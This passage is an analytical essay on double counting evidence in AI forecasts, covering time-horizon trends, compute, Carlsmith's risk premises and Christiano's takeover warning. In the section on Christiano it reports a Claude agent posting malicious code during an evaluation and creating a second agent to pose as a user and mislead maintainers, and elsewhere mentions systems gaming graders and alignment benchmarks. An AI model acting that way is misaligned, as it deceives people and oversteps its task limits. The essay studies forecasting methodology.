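|---|---|
| 7 months each | 70 months |
| 4.5 months each | 45 months |
| 7 months at first, then each 10% shorter | 46 months |
| 4.5 months at first, then each 10% shorter | 29 months |
| The same, with AI also speeding up research | 21 months |

The last row uses Jurkovic's central figures and leaves out the model's smaller adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased systems.

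A faster start or a shrinking doubling time alone takes about 25 months off the original 70, and together they take off 41. The accelerating curve completes infinitely many doublings in 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, the same time that ten doublings take at a constant 4.5 months each.

### Does AI assistance explain the faster trend?

Lifland and Jurkovic cite the same observation, a doubling time of 3.5 months compared with 7, to support both their 4.5-month starting doubling time and their accelerating curve. They also argue for the curve on the conceptual ground that, for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

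In an online exchange with Lifland, a critic objected to combining this curve with the speedup from AI-assisted research. The critic argued that the model assumes AI is already accelerating research, which would explain METR's faster trend by itself, so also citing that trend as a reason for an accelerating curve would be double counting. Lifland replied that the two mechanisms are separate. AI could speed up research, and long horizons could also be easier to double than short ones.

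AI assistance and an accelerating curve are separate causes and can both be real, but the faster trend may be evidence for only one of them. If AI assistance fully explained the faster trend, the trend would give no reason to add an accelerating curve. Whether adding the curve counts the same evidence twice therefore depends on how much of the faster trend AI assistance can explain.

Jurkovic guessed that AI made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024, and the model uses about 10%. Since algorithms account for half of overall progress, a 10% speedup makes overall progress 5% faster, which shortens a doubling time of 7 months to 6.7. Even a 30% speedup shortens it only to 6.1 months. On these estimates, AI's speedup of algorithmic progress explains very little of the observed fall to 3.5 months.

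The published code behaved differently. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a critique of the model and tested the code by running it backwards from 2025. With Jurkovic's central settings, the accelerating curve fit METR's past measurements poorly. The code also implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, which contradicted Jurkovic's estimate. That speedup would cut a 7-month doubling time to 4.2 months, so in the code, AI assistance did account for most of the faster trend.

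The AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces most of the poor match to a bug. The code was supposed to raise the research speedup gradually from its starting value to its final one, but raised it too early. With Lifland's final value of 8.5, research halfway to a superhuman coder went 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting the bug made the median arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later. For the ten doublings in the table, the published code gives 17 months instead of 21.

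After the correction, the accelerating curve fits the past much better, which the authors attribute partly to luck because they had never run this test. The curve with a constant doubling time fits worse, as expected, because it uses a doubling time of 4.5 months and the historical average was 7. Running a model backwards is a good way to catch this kind of double count, because a model with two mechanisms that each account for the whole speedup will show slower past progress than actually occurred.

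The critic was therefore right about the code but wrong about the model Lifland meant to build. The model does contain a smaller double count. Its starting multiplier of 1.1 compares research in 2025 with research that uses no AI at all, but the model applies it to the pace of 2024. *Response to titotal's critique* acknowledges in an appendix that this didn't make sense, because AI was already making research 3% to 8% faster during 2024. The model counted that help once in the 2024 pace and again in the multiplier. Removing the repetition adds less than a month to the 21 months in the table.

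### The starting pace and the shape of the curve

Someone who assumes an accelerating curve can properly use the faster trend to set both the starting pace and the rate of acceleration, although this looks like a more obvious double count. One record can determine both, just as one set of points can determine both the height and the slope of a line. titotal fitted such a curve to METR's data, with no separate research speedup, and got a starting doubling time of 4.6 months, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. Those values are close to the model's 4.5 months and 10%, so a single fit to the data supports the model's two values together.

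The record is much weaker evidence on whether to assume an accelerating curve at all. titotal found another curve with three parameters that fitted the record equally well. That curve gave a horizon of a few months by 2030, when the first curve had already reached infinity.

The overlap arises when a forecaster decides how much weight to give the accelerating curve. Suppose the forecaster considers three possibilities: the 7-month trend continues, progress switched to a faster constant pace in 2024, or progress keeps accelerating. Suppose also that the 2024 and 2025 measurements had a 20% chance of showing progress as fast as they did under the first possibility, and an 80% chance under each of the others. The measurements then favour acceleration over the 7-month trend by a factor of 4, but they don't favour it over a switch to a faster constant pace.

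A forecaster who uses 4.5 months even for the constant curve has already largely abandoned the 7-month trend. If they give the constant and accelerating curves equal weight, ten doublings take 37 months on average. Also applying the factor of 4 would raise the weight on acceleration from 50% to 80% and cut the average to 32 months, but it would count the faster measurements twice, because the forecaster already used them to choose the 4.5.

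Lifland and Jurkovic don't say how much the faster trend contributed to their 45% and 40%, so their text shows a possible overlap but not its size. *Response to titotal's critique* agrees that the recent speedup isn't strong evidence for acceleration. It relies instead on conceptual arguments, and says they should have put the weight above 45%. The main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that a superhuman system only needs a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime. Whether or not the main argument is right, it doesn't draw on the 2024 data, so combining it with the faster starting pace doesn't count any evidence twice.

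Part of the speedup may also come from how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models were probably still in the last part of this easier range in early 2024. Whatever part of the speedup this explains is not evidence for an accelerating curve or for AI-assisted research.

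By December 2025, corrections and improvements had moved Lifland's median for this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Little of the change came from removing double counts. The largest single revision in May 2025, a 13-month shift, accounted better for diminishing returns to research.

### Compute growth is already in the slope

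If compute growth helped drive the trend, the slope already includes its effect, as does Davidson's forecast when he counts trials by compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to estimate how much of the slope depends on compute growth.

Their argument starts from two assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Better algorithms become harder to find as efficiency rises. But if compute for experiments grows at a constant rate, efficiency soon settles into growing at a rate proportional to it. Everything that lengthens horizons then ultimately follows compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the authors conclude that:

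future horizon growth = (past horizon growth/past compute growth) × future compute growth

If the growth rate of compute halves, a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14. As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

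OpenAI reportedly projects that its compute will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, a model would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need fall in the slow period.

In the ten-doublings example, the first three years bring about 5.1 doublings at 7 months each. If compute growth then halves, the remaining 4.9 take 14 months each, and the total time rises from 70 months to about 104.

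So a forecaster who extends METR's trend should adjust it for compute only if they expect the growth rate of compute to change, and then only once. Lifland and Jurkovic's other model already halves the growth of compute from 2029, so a reader who added the delays from Whitfill and colleagues to its output would count the slowdown twice. A forecaster who slows the trend for compute also shouldn't slow it again because algorithmic progress needs compute, since the formula already includes that effect.

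A forecaster can still make two downward adjustments if they cover different periods. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. They stretched the scenario's timetable to match, then lengthened it again because they expected slower growth in compute and staff. This is not a double count, because the first adjustment reflects progress in 2025 and the second reflects a slowdown expected later.

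The formula is less secure than it looks. The number of researchers and the money they spent also grew over the same period, and we can't tell from a steady trend which of several steadily growing inputs caused it. Whitfill and colleagues note that their result holds if growth in the research workforce slows along with growth in compute, but not if AI systems can speed up research without more compute, which their main model assumes they can't. A forecaster who subtracts their full delay and then adds the full research speedup from AI 2027 is therefore combining two contradictory models.

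The recent, faster slope may include a temporary boost. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute. Companies can raise that share from almost nothing only once. If that increase made recent progress fast, the 4.3-month doubling time partly reflects growth that can't continue, even if total compute keeps growing at the same rate.

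### New data for both the level and the slope

The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of December 2025. It relates time horizons to effective compute, the training compute needed to match a system's performance using the methods of a fixed year. Growth in compute and AI-assisted research both raise effective compute, while the shape of the curve depends separately on how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs. This separation makes it harder to use one speedup to justify two parts of the model. The simulation also begins in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened.

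Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had switched to METR's new measurements and added three recent models. They also cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), partly because of those same measurements and models.

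A forecaster can use one new measurement to update both the current level of a trend and its slope without counting the evidence twice, provided they estimate the two together. The level determines how many doublings remain, and the slope determines how long each will take.

Suppose that a forecaster has readings at six-month intervals. The first four show one doubling every six months, and the fifth is two doublings above the fourth. Before the fifth reading, the forecaster expected a target ten doublings beyond that date's expected level to take 60 months. Their new estimate depends on how they use the surprise:

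| Use of the fifth reading | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Raise only the level | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| Fit one line to all five readings | 9.4 | 5 | 47 |
| Take the level from the fifth reading and the pace from the last two | 9 | 3 | 27 |

The single fit treats part of the jump as chance, so it raises both the level and the pace by less than the last reading alone would suggest. The 27 months come from two separate updates that each treat the whole jump as real, so if the last reading was a fluke, it distorts the forecast twice.

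The April update doesn't explain exactly how it weighed the data, but nothing in it shows double counting. It notes that the new models continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and a four-month doubling time is close to METR's 131 days for the longer period since 2023. METR's January figures replace its earlier ones, so they shouldn't count as a second observation of rapid progress. A forecaster who had relied on the earlier doubling time of 165 days should move to 131 days and no further.

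The trend's slope is also a more robust estimate than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent pace.

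Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This change is harder to judge, since that model was also one of the three whose measured horizons had just gone into the trend. It reflects new evidence about the requirement if the model was more useful than he would expect from its measured horizon, but if he was impressed that it could do longer tasks, the trend already included that. He doesn't specify which in the update. The change removes about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by a little over six months at a constant pace of one doubling every four months, and by less on an accelerating curve.

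Worry about double counting can also lead to adjusting too little. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* concludes that its author's earlier forecast was too low. The forecast started from the 2019–2025 trend, which implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised this to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and doubling every 4.3 months for a year would have taken it to about 35. Claude Opus 4.6 soon measured about 12. Some adjustment was legitimate, because a line fitted to seven years of data gives the latest years only part of the weight.

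Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other uses revenue. The three barely changed their forecast dates but became somewhat more confident. These are alternative estimates of one quantity, so using several of them is not double counting. But they overlap, because a better model tends to have a longer horizon, help engineers more and sell better.

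### AI assistance as a measured quantity

Until late 2026, the speedup from AI-assisted research was mostly a guess. METR's study of Anthropic, which Patel also cites, then estimated it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main estimate that the company's scores on a combined set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and says other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI.

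Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI is now making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 90% is about 70%. They had not expected such a large effect so soon. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

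The 1.9 speedup already includes the 1.7 from AI assistance, so a forecaster who multiplies the slope of an older trend by both gets progress 3.2 times as fast and counts the assistance twice. The 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent pace with its pace before October 2025, so applying it to a slope fitted to 2026 models would also count some of the acceleration twice. A model that simulates AI-assisted research, such as the AI Futures Project's, already includes some speedup for late 2026, so only the difference between that speedup and 1.7 is new.

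METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to the acceleration may also change. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that compute for experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI contributed less than METR estimated, and a forecaster who used the full 1.7 and then added an adjustment for experimental compute would count the same acceleration twice. Any speedup that came from experimental compute will also continue only if that compute keeps growing as quickly.

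## Double counting in forecasts of AI risk

No AI system has taken over the world, so people who forecast that risk have no past cases to work from. People who forecast when AGI will arrive can at least count the years without it and measure how fast AI systems improve. Someone who estimates the risk of a catastrophe usually starts from an analogy, a survey average or another person's estimate. Any of these may already reflect the arguments that the forecaster then uses to adjust it.

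Some people estimate the risk from AI by comparing it with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, while others compare it with a new and more intelligent species. Anyone who prefers the second comparison because AI could outthink people and pursue its own goals has already used those two facts, and shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk for them again.

Readers can also count evidence twice when one person repeats another's estimate. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed a not unreasonable estimate. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton was echoing a comment from someone at Anthropic. His agreement is some evidence, since he could have rejected the figure, but it is weaker evidence than if he had reached 10%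 independently.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a probability for every step, which makes overlaps easier to find. He estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. He considers systems that are better than any human at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.

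In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the same six probabilities, each conditional on all the premises above it being true. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the work.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
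| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | **5%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

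Carlsmith's 65% probability for the first premise draws on expert opinion and on Open Philanthropy's research, including the reports by Cotra and Davidson. It already reflects compute growth up to 2021, the failure to build AGI by then, and the dates experts predicted. A reader who adjusts the final 5% estimate for any of these counts that evidence twice.

The 5% also includes some doubt about the whole argument. Carlsmith thinks such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he says he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it. He tried to "hazily incorporate" these doubts into his probabilities. Someone who halves the 5% because predictions of doom have a poor record is probably counting some of the same doubt twice. Carlsmith doesn't say how much these doubts lowered his estimate, so nobody can calculate the overlap.

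In an estimate with six premises, a forecaster can easily count a general doubt six times. If the doubt justifies cutting the final risk by a quarter, but the forecaster cuts the probability of every premise by a quarter, the final risk falls by 82%, because 0.75⁶ is about 0.18. Carlsmith checked for biases of this kind by redoing the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The 35%, his new figure for the difficulty of building safe systems, is lower than the original 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build them.

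### What the superforecasters had already considered

The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their medians. This doesn't prove anyone made a mistake, because the median of many people's products can differ from the product of their medians. But a reader adjusting the superforecasters' view has to choose which figure to start from.

Whichever figure a reader chooses already reflects Carlsmith's arguments, because the superforecasters reviewed his report. A reader who finds those arguments stronger than the superforecasters did can reasonably replace the superforecasters' judgement with their own. But starting from 1% and then adding the arguments at full strength would count them twice. Evidence that appeared after the final forecasts in May 2023 is new, except where the superforecasters had predicted it.

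It is harder to know what went into the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts were supposed to exchange arguments about several threats to humanity, and large disagreements remained at the end. One participant has since said that their group barely argued. If that was typical, the final forecasts reflect the opposing arguments less than the tournament's design suggests, so a reader who adjusts the forecasts for those arguments double counts less evidence.

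The institute later studied disagreement between people concerned about AI and sceptics. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic gave this a 0.12% chance of beginning before 2100. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance to a milder outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median concerned participant gave it 32%. A reader who raises the sceptics' 1% because a disaster could fall short of extinction counts that possibility twice, since the milder definition already includes it.

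Carlsmith barely changed his estimate after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. One of his reasons was that he had already allowed for many thoughtful people seeing less risk than he does. This can be a good reason, depending on how confidently he expected their answer. Suppose someone at 5% would have moved to 8% if the superforecasters had matched or exceeded their estimate. If they were 80% sure that the superforecasters would come in lower, the lower result should move them only to 4.25%:

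0.8 × 4.25% + 0.2 × 8% = 5%

If they had thought the two results equally likely, the lower one should have moved them to 2%. Carlsmith thinks he would have expected a lower number, but he didn't write down a forecast beforehand, so the size of his allowance is uncertain.

### Fast progress in two steps of a forecast

Rapid AI progress can affect a risk estimate twice without double counting. It makes powerful AI likely to arrive sooner, and an earlier arrival is more dangerous because people have less time to prepare.

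Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance if powerful AI arrives before 2035 and an 8% chance if it arrives between 2035 and 2070. News of fast progress then changes their view of when it will arrive:

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival before 2035 | 20% | 50% |
| Arrival from 2035 to 2070 | 50% | 30% |
| No arrival by 2070 | 30% | 20% |
| **Arrival by 2070** | **70%** | **80%** |
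| **Catastrophe, given arrival by 2070** | **11.4%** | **15.5%** |
| **Catastrophe by 2070** | **8%** | **12.4%** |

The chance of catastrophe given arrival rises from 11.4% to 15.5% because early arrivals now make up more of the total, even though the forecaster hasn't changed the 20% or the 8%. A forecaster who updated only the chance of arrival would get 80% × 11.4%, or 9.1%, which is too low.

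The forecaster double counts if they now raise the 20% to 30% because there is so little time to prepare. The 20% was already the chance of catastrophe with little time to prepare. The change would bring the risk to 50% × 30% + 30% × 8%, or 17.4%.

A smaller increase might be justified if the news points to 2027 rather than 2034, since the 20% is an average over the early dates. Fast progress may also matter for a reason other than preparation time. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argues that once AI can do all AI research, improvements in AI may produce more and better automated researchers, which improve AI further. If the forecaster had not considered this argument, it could justify estimating the danger of an early arrival at more than 20%.

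Carlsmith's estimate allows both adjustments. He explains his 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems partly by remarking that 50 years is a long time to make progress. A reader who expects powerful systems within a few years can therefore raise that premise as well as the first one. Raising the first to 95% and the difficulty premise to 55%, for example, increases the product from 5% to about 10%. The same reader could also raise the fourth premise if governments will have less time to respond to early accidents. Raising it on the grounds that haste makes systems harder to align (to give the goals their developers intend) would be a mistake, because the fourth premise already assumes that safe systems are much harder to build.

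In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises. A reader who starts from the later estimate can't tell how much of the increase came from shorter timelines, and may adjust for shorter timelines a second time.

The result is very different with the superforecasters' medians. Even if the first three premises were certain, the product of the medians would rise only from 0.2% to 0.5%, because most of the superforecasters' doubt is about what happens after deployment. Anyone who cites fast progress to raise that estimate much further would need to explain why fast progress makes a large accident or a permanent loss of control more likely.

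### Christiano's warning

In his Toronto lectures in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling the risk "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be against the US military.

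A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. This is consistent with his earlier coin flip. A constant 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years, but he expects much of the risk to come later, and the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down.

The 10% also already includes Christiano's view of how soon superintelligence might arrive. He gives it a one in three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. A reader who had thought this only a third as likely might triple his 10% to 30% because superintelligence now seemed much nearer. That would imply about a nine in ten chance that superintelligence would take over if it arrived, far more than his own figures require.

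Christiano's warning rests partly on how companies train AI. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that training rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. His example is a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When human maintainers got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and tried to persuade them that the code was reasonable.

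A reader who had already raised their estimate because of this incident, or because AI systems often game their graders, should not raise it again after hearing the lecture. The same applies to a reader who had already taken recent AI progress into account. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view partly because of METR's findings about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month.

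Suppose Christiano's warning would multiply the odds of a takeover by 4 for someone who knew nothing about AI. Suppose also that gaming the grader accounts for a factor of 2 and recent progress for a factor of 1.6, which leaves 1.25 for everything else. A reader who started at 5% and has already counted the first two should be at 14%. The warning should then move them to 17%, but using the full factor of 4 would count the first two again and move them to 40%.

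The remaining 1.25 stands for Christiano's judgement and for arguments the reader hasn't met. One of those arguments may be his argument about security. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a rival can steal a company's methods, slowing down for safety becomes harder, because the rival could use them to race ahead. This concern is separate from concerns about how the AI systems themselves behave.

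Other warnings from that autumn are based on much of the same evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) attributes the alarm of several researchers and industry leaders, including Christiano, to a wave of misalignment incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress. Someone who has already read about the incidents and the acceleration should count only what each new warning adds, as with the converted sceptics.

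It can be hard to tell whether a particular reader has made this mistake. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, says that recent events had already led him to expect huge changes within months rather than years, and that Christiano's interview "adds further fuel". If he shortened his timelines again because of the same events, he counted them twice. But he also discusses Christiano's takeover scenario and the companies' weak security, either of which could have been new to him.

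### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, and in October METR reviewed the section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, as the company claimed. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

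The review and Christiano's warning both concern AI systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. But METR assessed models that existed in July 2026, while Christiano was forecasting what might happen with much more capable ones. Low risk in July is therefore compatible with high risk over the next three years. A reader whose estimate already assumes that current models are too weak to take over gets little further reassurance from METR's agreement.

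The review overlaps even more with Anthropic's own report. Jurkovic and colleagues call their work relatively lightweight, and they used only the internal version of that report. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How much METR's criticism should change someone's mind depends on what they have already read. Suppose a reader of the public report thinks there is a 25% probability that the monitoring is seriously weak. If METR would make this criticism 60% of the time when the monitoring is seriously weak and 20% of the time when it isn't, the criticism has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise the reader's probability to 50%. For an Anthropic employee who has already studied the withheld examples, the ratio might be close to 1.

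METR had far more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both reviews come from one organisation and cover the same generation of models, so they are not fully independent, but the November review adds some evidence because it draws on the extra data.

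### Counting the absence of catastrophe twice

Double counting can also make a risk estimate too low. By the end of 2026, AI research will have gone 70 years without an AI takeover. From this record, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of a takeover in the next year. A forecaster who then lowers the estimate because AI has never taken over counts the same 70 years twice, as if the record were 140 years long, which gives 1/142, or 0.7%.

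The record of years without an AI takeover calls for caution even when it is counted only once, because for most of those years no AI system could have taken over, however badly it was designed. This lack of capability is also METR's main reason for thinking that the risk in July was low. Someone who cites the uneventful past, the weakness of current models and METR's agreement as three separate reassurances is relying largely on the single fact that AI systems have been too weak to take over, which will stop being true if capabilities keep growing.

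Using forecasters' track records can lead to the same mistake. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. On average it takes 50 years for one to happen, and until then the people who predict almost no risk have the better record. Suppose a reader starts by giving equal weight to a forecaster who says 2% and one who says zero, so the reader's own estimate is 1%. After 50 years without a catastrophe, that estimate should fall to 0.53%. If the reader then gives the second forecaster more weight for having the better record, the same 50 years are counted twice and the estimate falls to 0.23%.

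Safety tests can overlap in this way too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons to think that its models are unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment, including experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment of the current ones. If that experience consists partly of similar assessments, a flaw in the method could affect both pieces of evidence. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

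Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of a company's models share a hidden misalignment, and otherwise none of them has it. The company's assessment has an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of having a blind spot. A sound assessment misses the misalignment one time in ten, while one with the blind spot always misses it. Models without the misalignment always pass. One clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 3.0%, and a clean result on a second model lowers it to 2.3%. Someone who treated the two results as independent would get 0.9%. No number of clean results from the same assessment could bring the probability below about 2.2%, because they can't rule out the blind spot.

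## Forming a prior after the evidence is known

Most of the examples so far begin with a probability someone held before seeing the evidence, but few AI forecasters have one. Anyone who chooses a prior for AGI in late 2026 already knows how fast compute has grown and how good AI systems have become at mathematics, and can only try to imagine not knowing. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether imagining this makes sense, because scientists do something similar when they judge a new theory by facts known before anyone proposed it.

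### The problem of old evidence

The standard statement of the difficulty is in Clark Glymour's *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980). His main example is the orbit of Mercury. The point at which the planet comes closest to the sun moves a little faster than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. Physicists found this a very strong argument for the theory. Glymour's reasoning, for a theory T and a known fact e, is that Bayesians can't explain why:

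1. Evidence supports a theory if it raises the theory's probability, so that P(T | e) is greater than P(T).
2. Scientists already knew e when T appeared, so P(e) = 1.
3. A fact that is already certain remains certain if one supposes that T is true, so P(e | T) = 1.
4. By Bayes' rule, P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T)/P(e) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T).

It follows that old evidence can never support a new theory, which Glymour considers absurd. Allowing for a little doubt about the evidence hardly helps. If T implies e, and scientists are already 98% sure of e, then becoming certain of e raises the probability of T from 20% to only 20.4%. *The problem of old evidence*, a post on a Bayesian statistics blog, quotes the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, who rank this among the most troubling and persistent challenges to the Bayesian account.

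Glymour's conclusion partly supports a forecaster's worry about double counting, because a fact should not change a probability that already reflects it. But nobody had thought of general relativity when the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was discovered, so no earlier probability for the theory could have taken the anomaly into account.

The astronomer William Jefferys says in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. In ordinary statistics, a likelihood is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, and it doesn't become 1 when someone looks at the data. Glymour mentions a coin that lands heads twice and tails once. A fair coin does this 37.5% of the time, and a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time does it 44% of the time. Those figures are still the right ones to use after the flips.

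This deals with the likelihood but not the prior. Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 implies an 82% chance of 64 failures in a row, and the calculation would give the same result in 1956 or 2026. Judging how plausible 1/300 was before the failures is harder, because no formula gives the answer.

### The probability one would have had

A natural reply to Glymour is to use counterfactual probabilities, the ones a person would have had without knowing the evidence. For the coin they are easy to find, because there was a moment just before the flips. Glymour doubts that there is such a moment in science. The French astronomer Le Verrier calculated Mercury's extra motion in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both had used an approximation that might have produced the whole effect by mistake, and Eric Doolittle did not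 confirm Newcomb's figure by a different method until 1912. Confidence in the evidence grew over sixty years and may have fallen at times, so no single date separates not knowing the evidence from knowing it.

It is also unclear how far back to go. Glymour supposes that astronomers around 1900 had measured the sun's bending of light. A physicist judging general relativity later would have to imagine not knowing the result. But someone who imagined holding nineteenth-century beliefs would still have thought some bending quite likely, for reasons unrelated to Einstein.

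Changing one probability and leaving the rest alone can also produce nonsense. Suppose a new theory has a probability of 20% and implies the evidence, while its rivals share the other 80% and the evidence has a 50% chance if one of them is true. A scientist who estimates the probability of the evidence from the rivals alone gets 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Bayes' rule then gives the new theory 20/40, or 50%, and the rivals 40/40, or 100%, which add up to 150%. Including the new theory raises the probability of the evidence to 60%, and the theory and its rivals then get 33% and 67%.

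Glymour describes a procedure that avoids this, using a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The forecaster lowers the probability of the evidence to its historical value, adjusts their other probabilities to match, and then updates on the evidence again. Suppose they are 99% sure of some fact, and give a hypothesis a 30% chance if the fact is true and 5% if it is false, so their current probability for the hypothesis is just under 30%. If they would once have thought the fact 40% likely, their earlier probability for the hypothesis was 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. Learning the fact again brings it back to about 30%.

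The procedure shows that the fact doubled the probability of the hypothesis, but it gives the forecaster no reason to go above 30%. Someone who applied the same likelihood ratio, about 2.4, to their current 30% would count the fact twice and reach 51%. Counterfactual probabilities can therefore measure how much a fact has already contributed to a belief, but they are a poor reason to change it.

Glymour's last objection is that scientists don't reason like this. If they did, most of their judgements about evidence would be unjustified, because few of them know enough history to say what they would have believed at the time.

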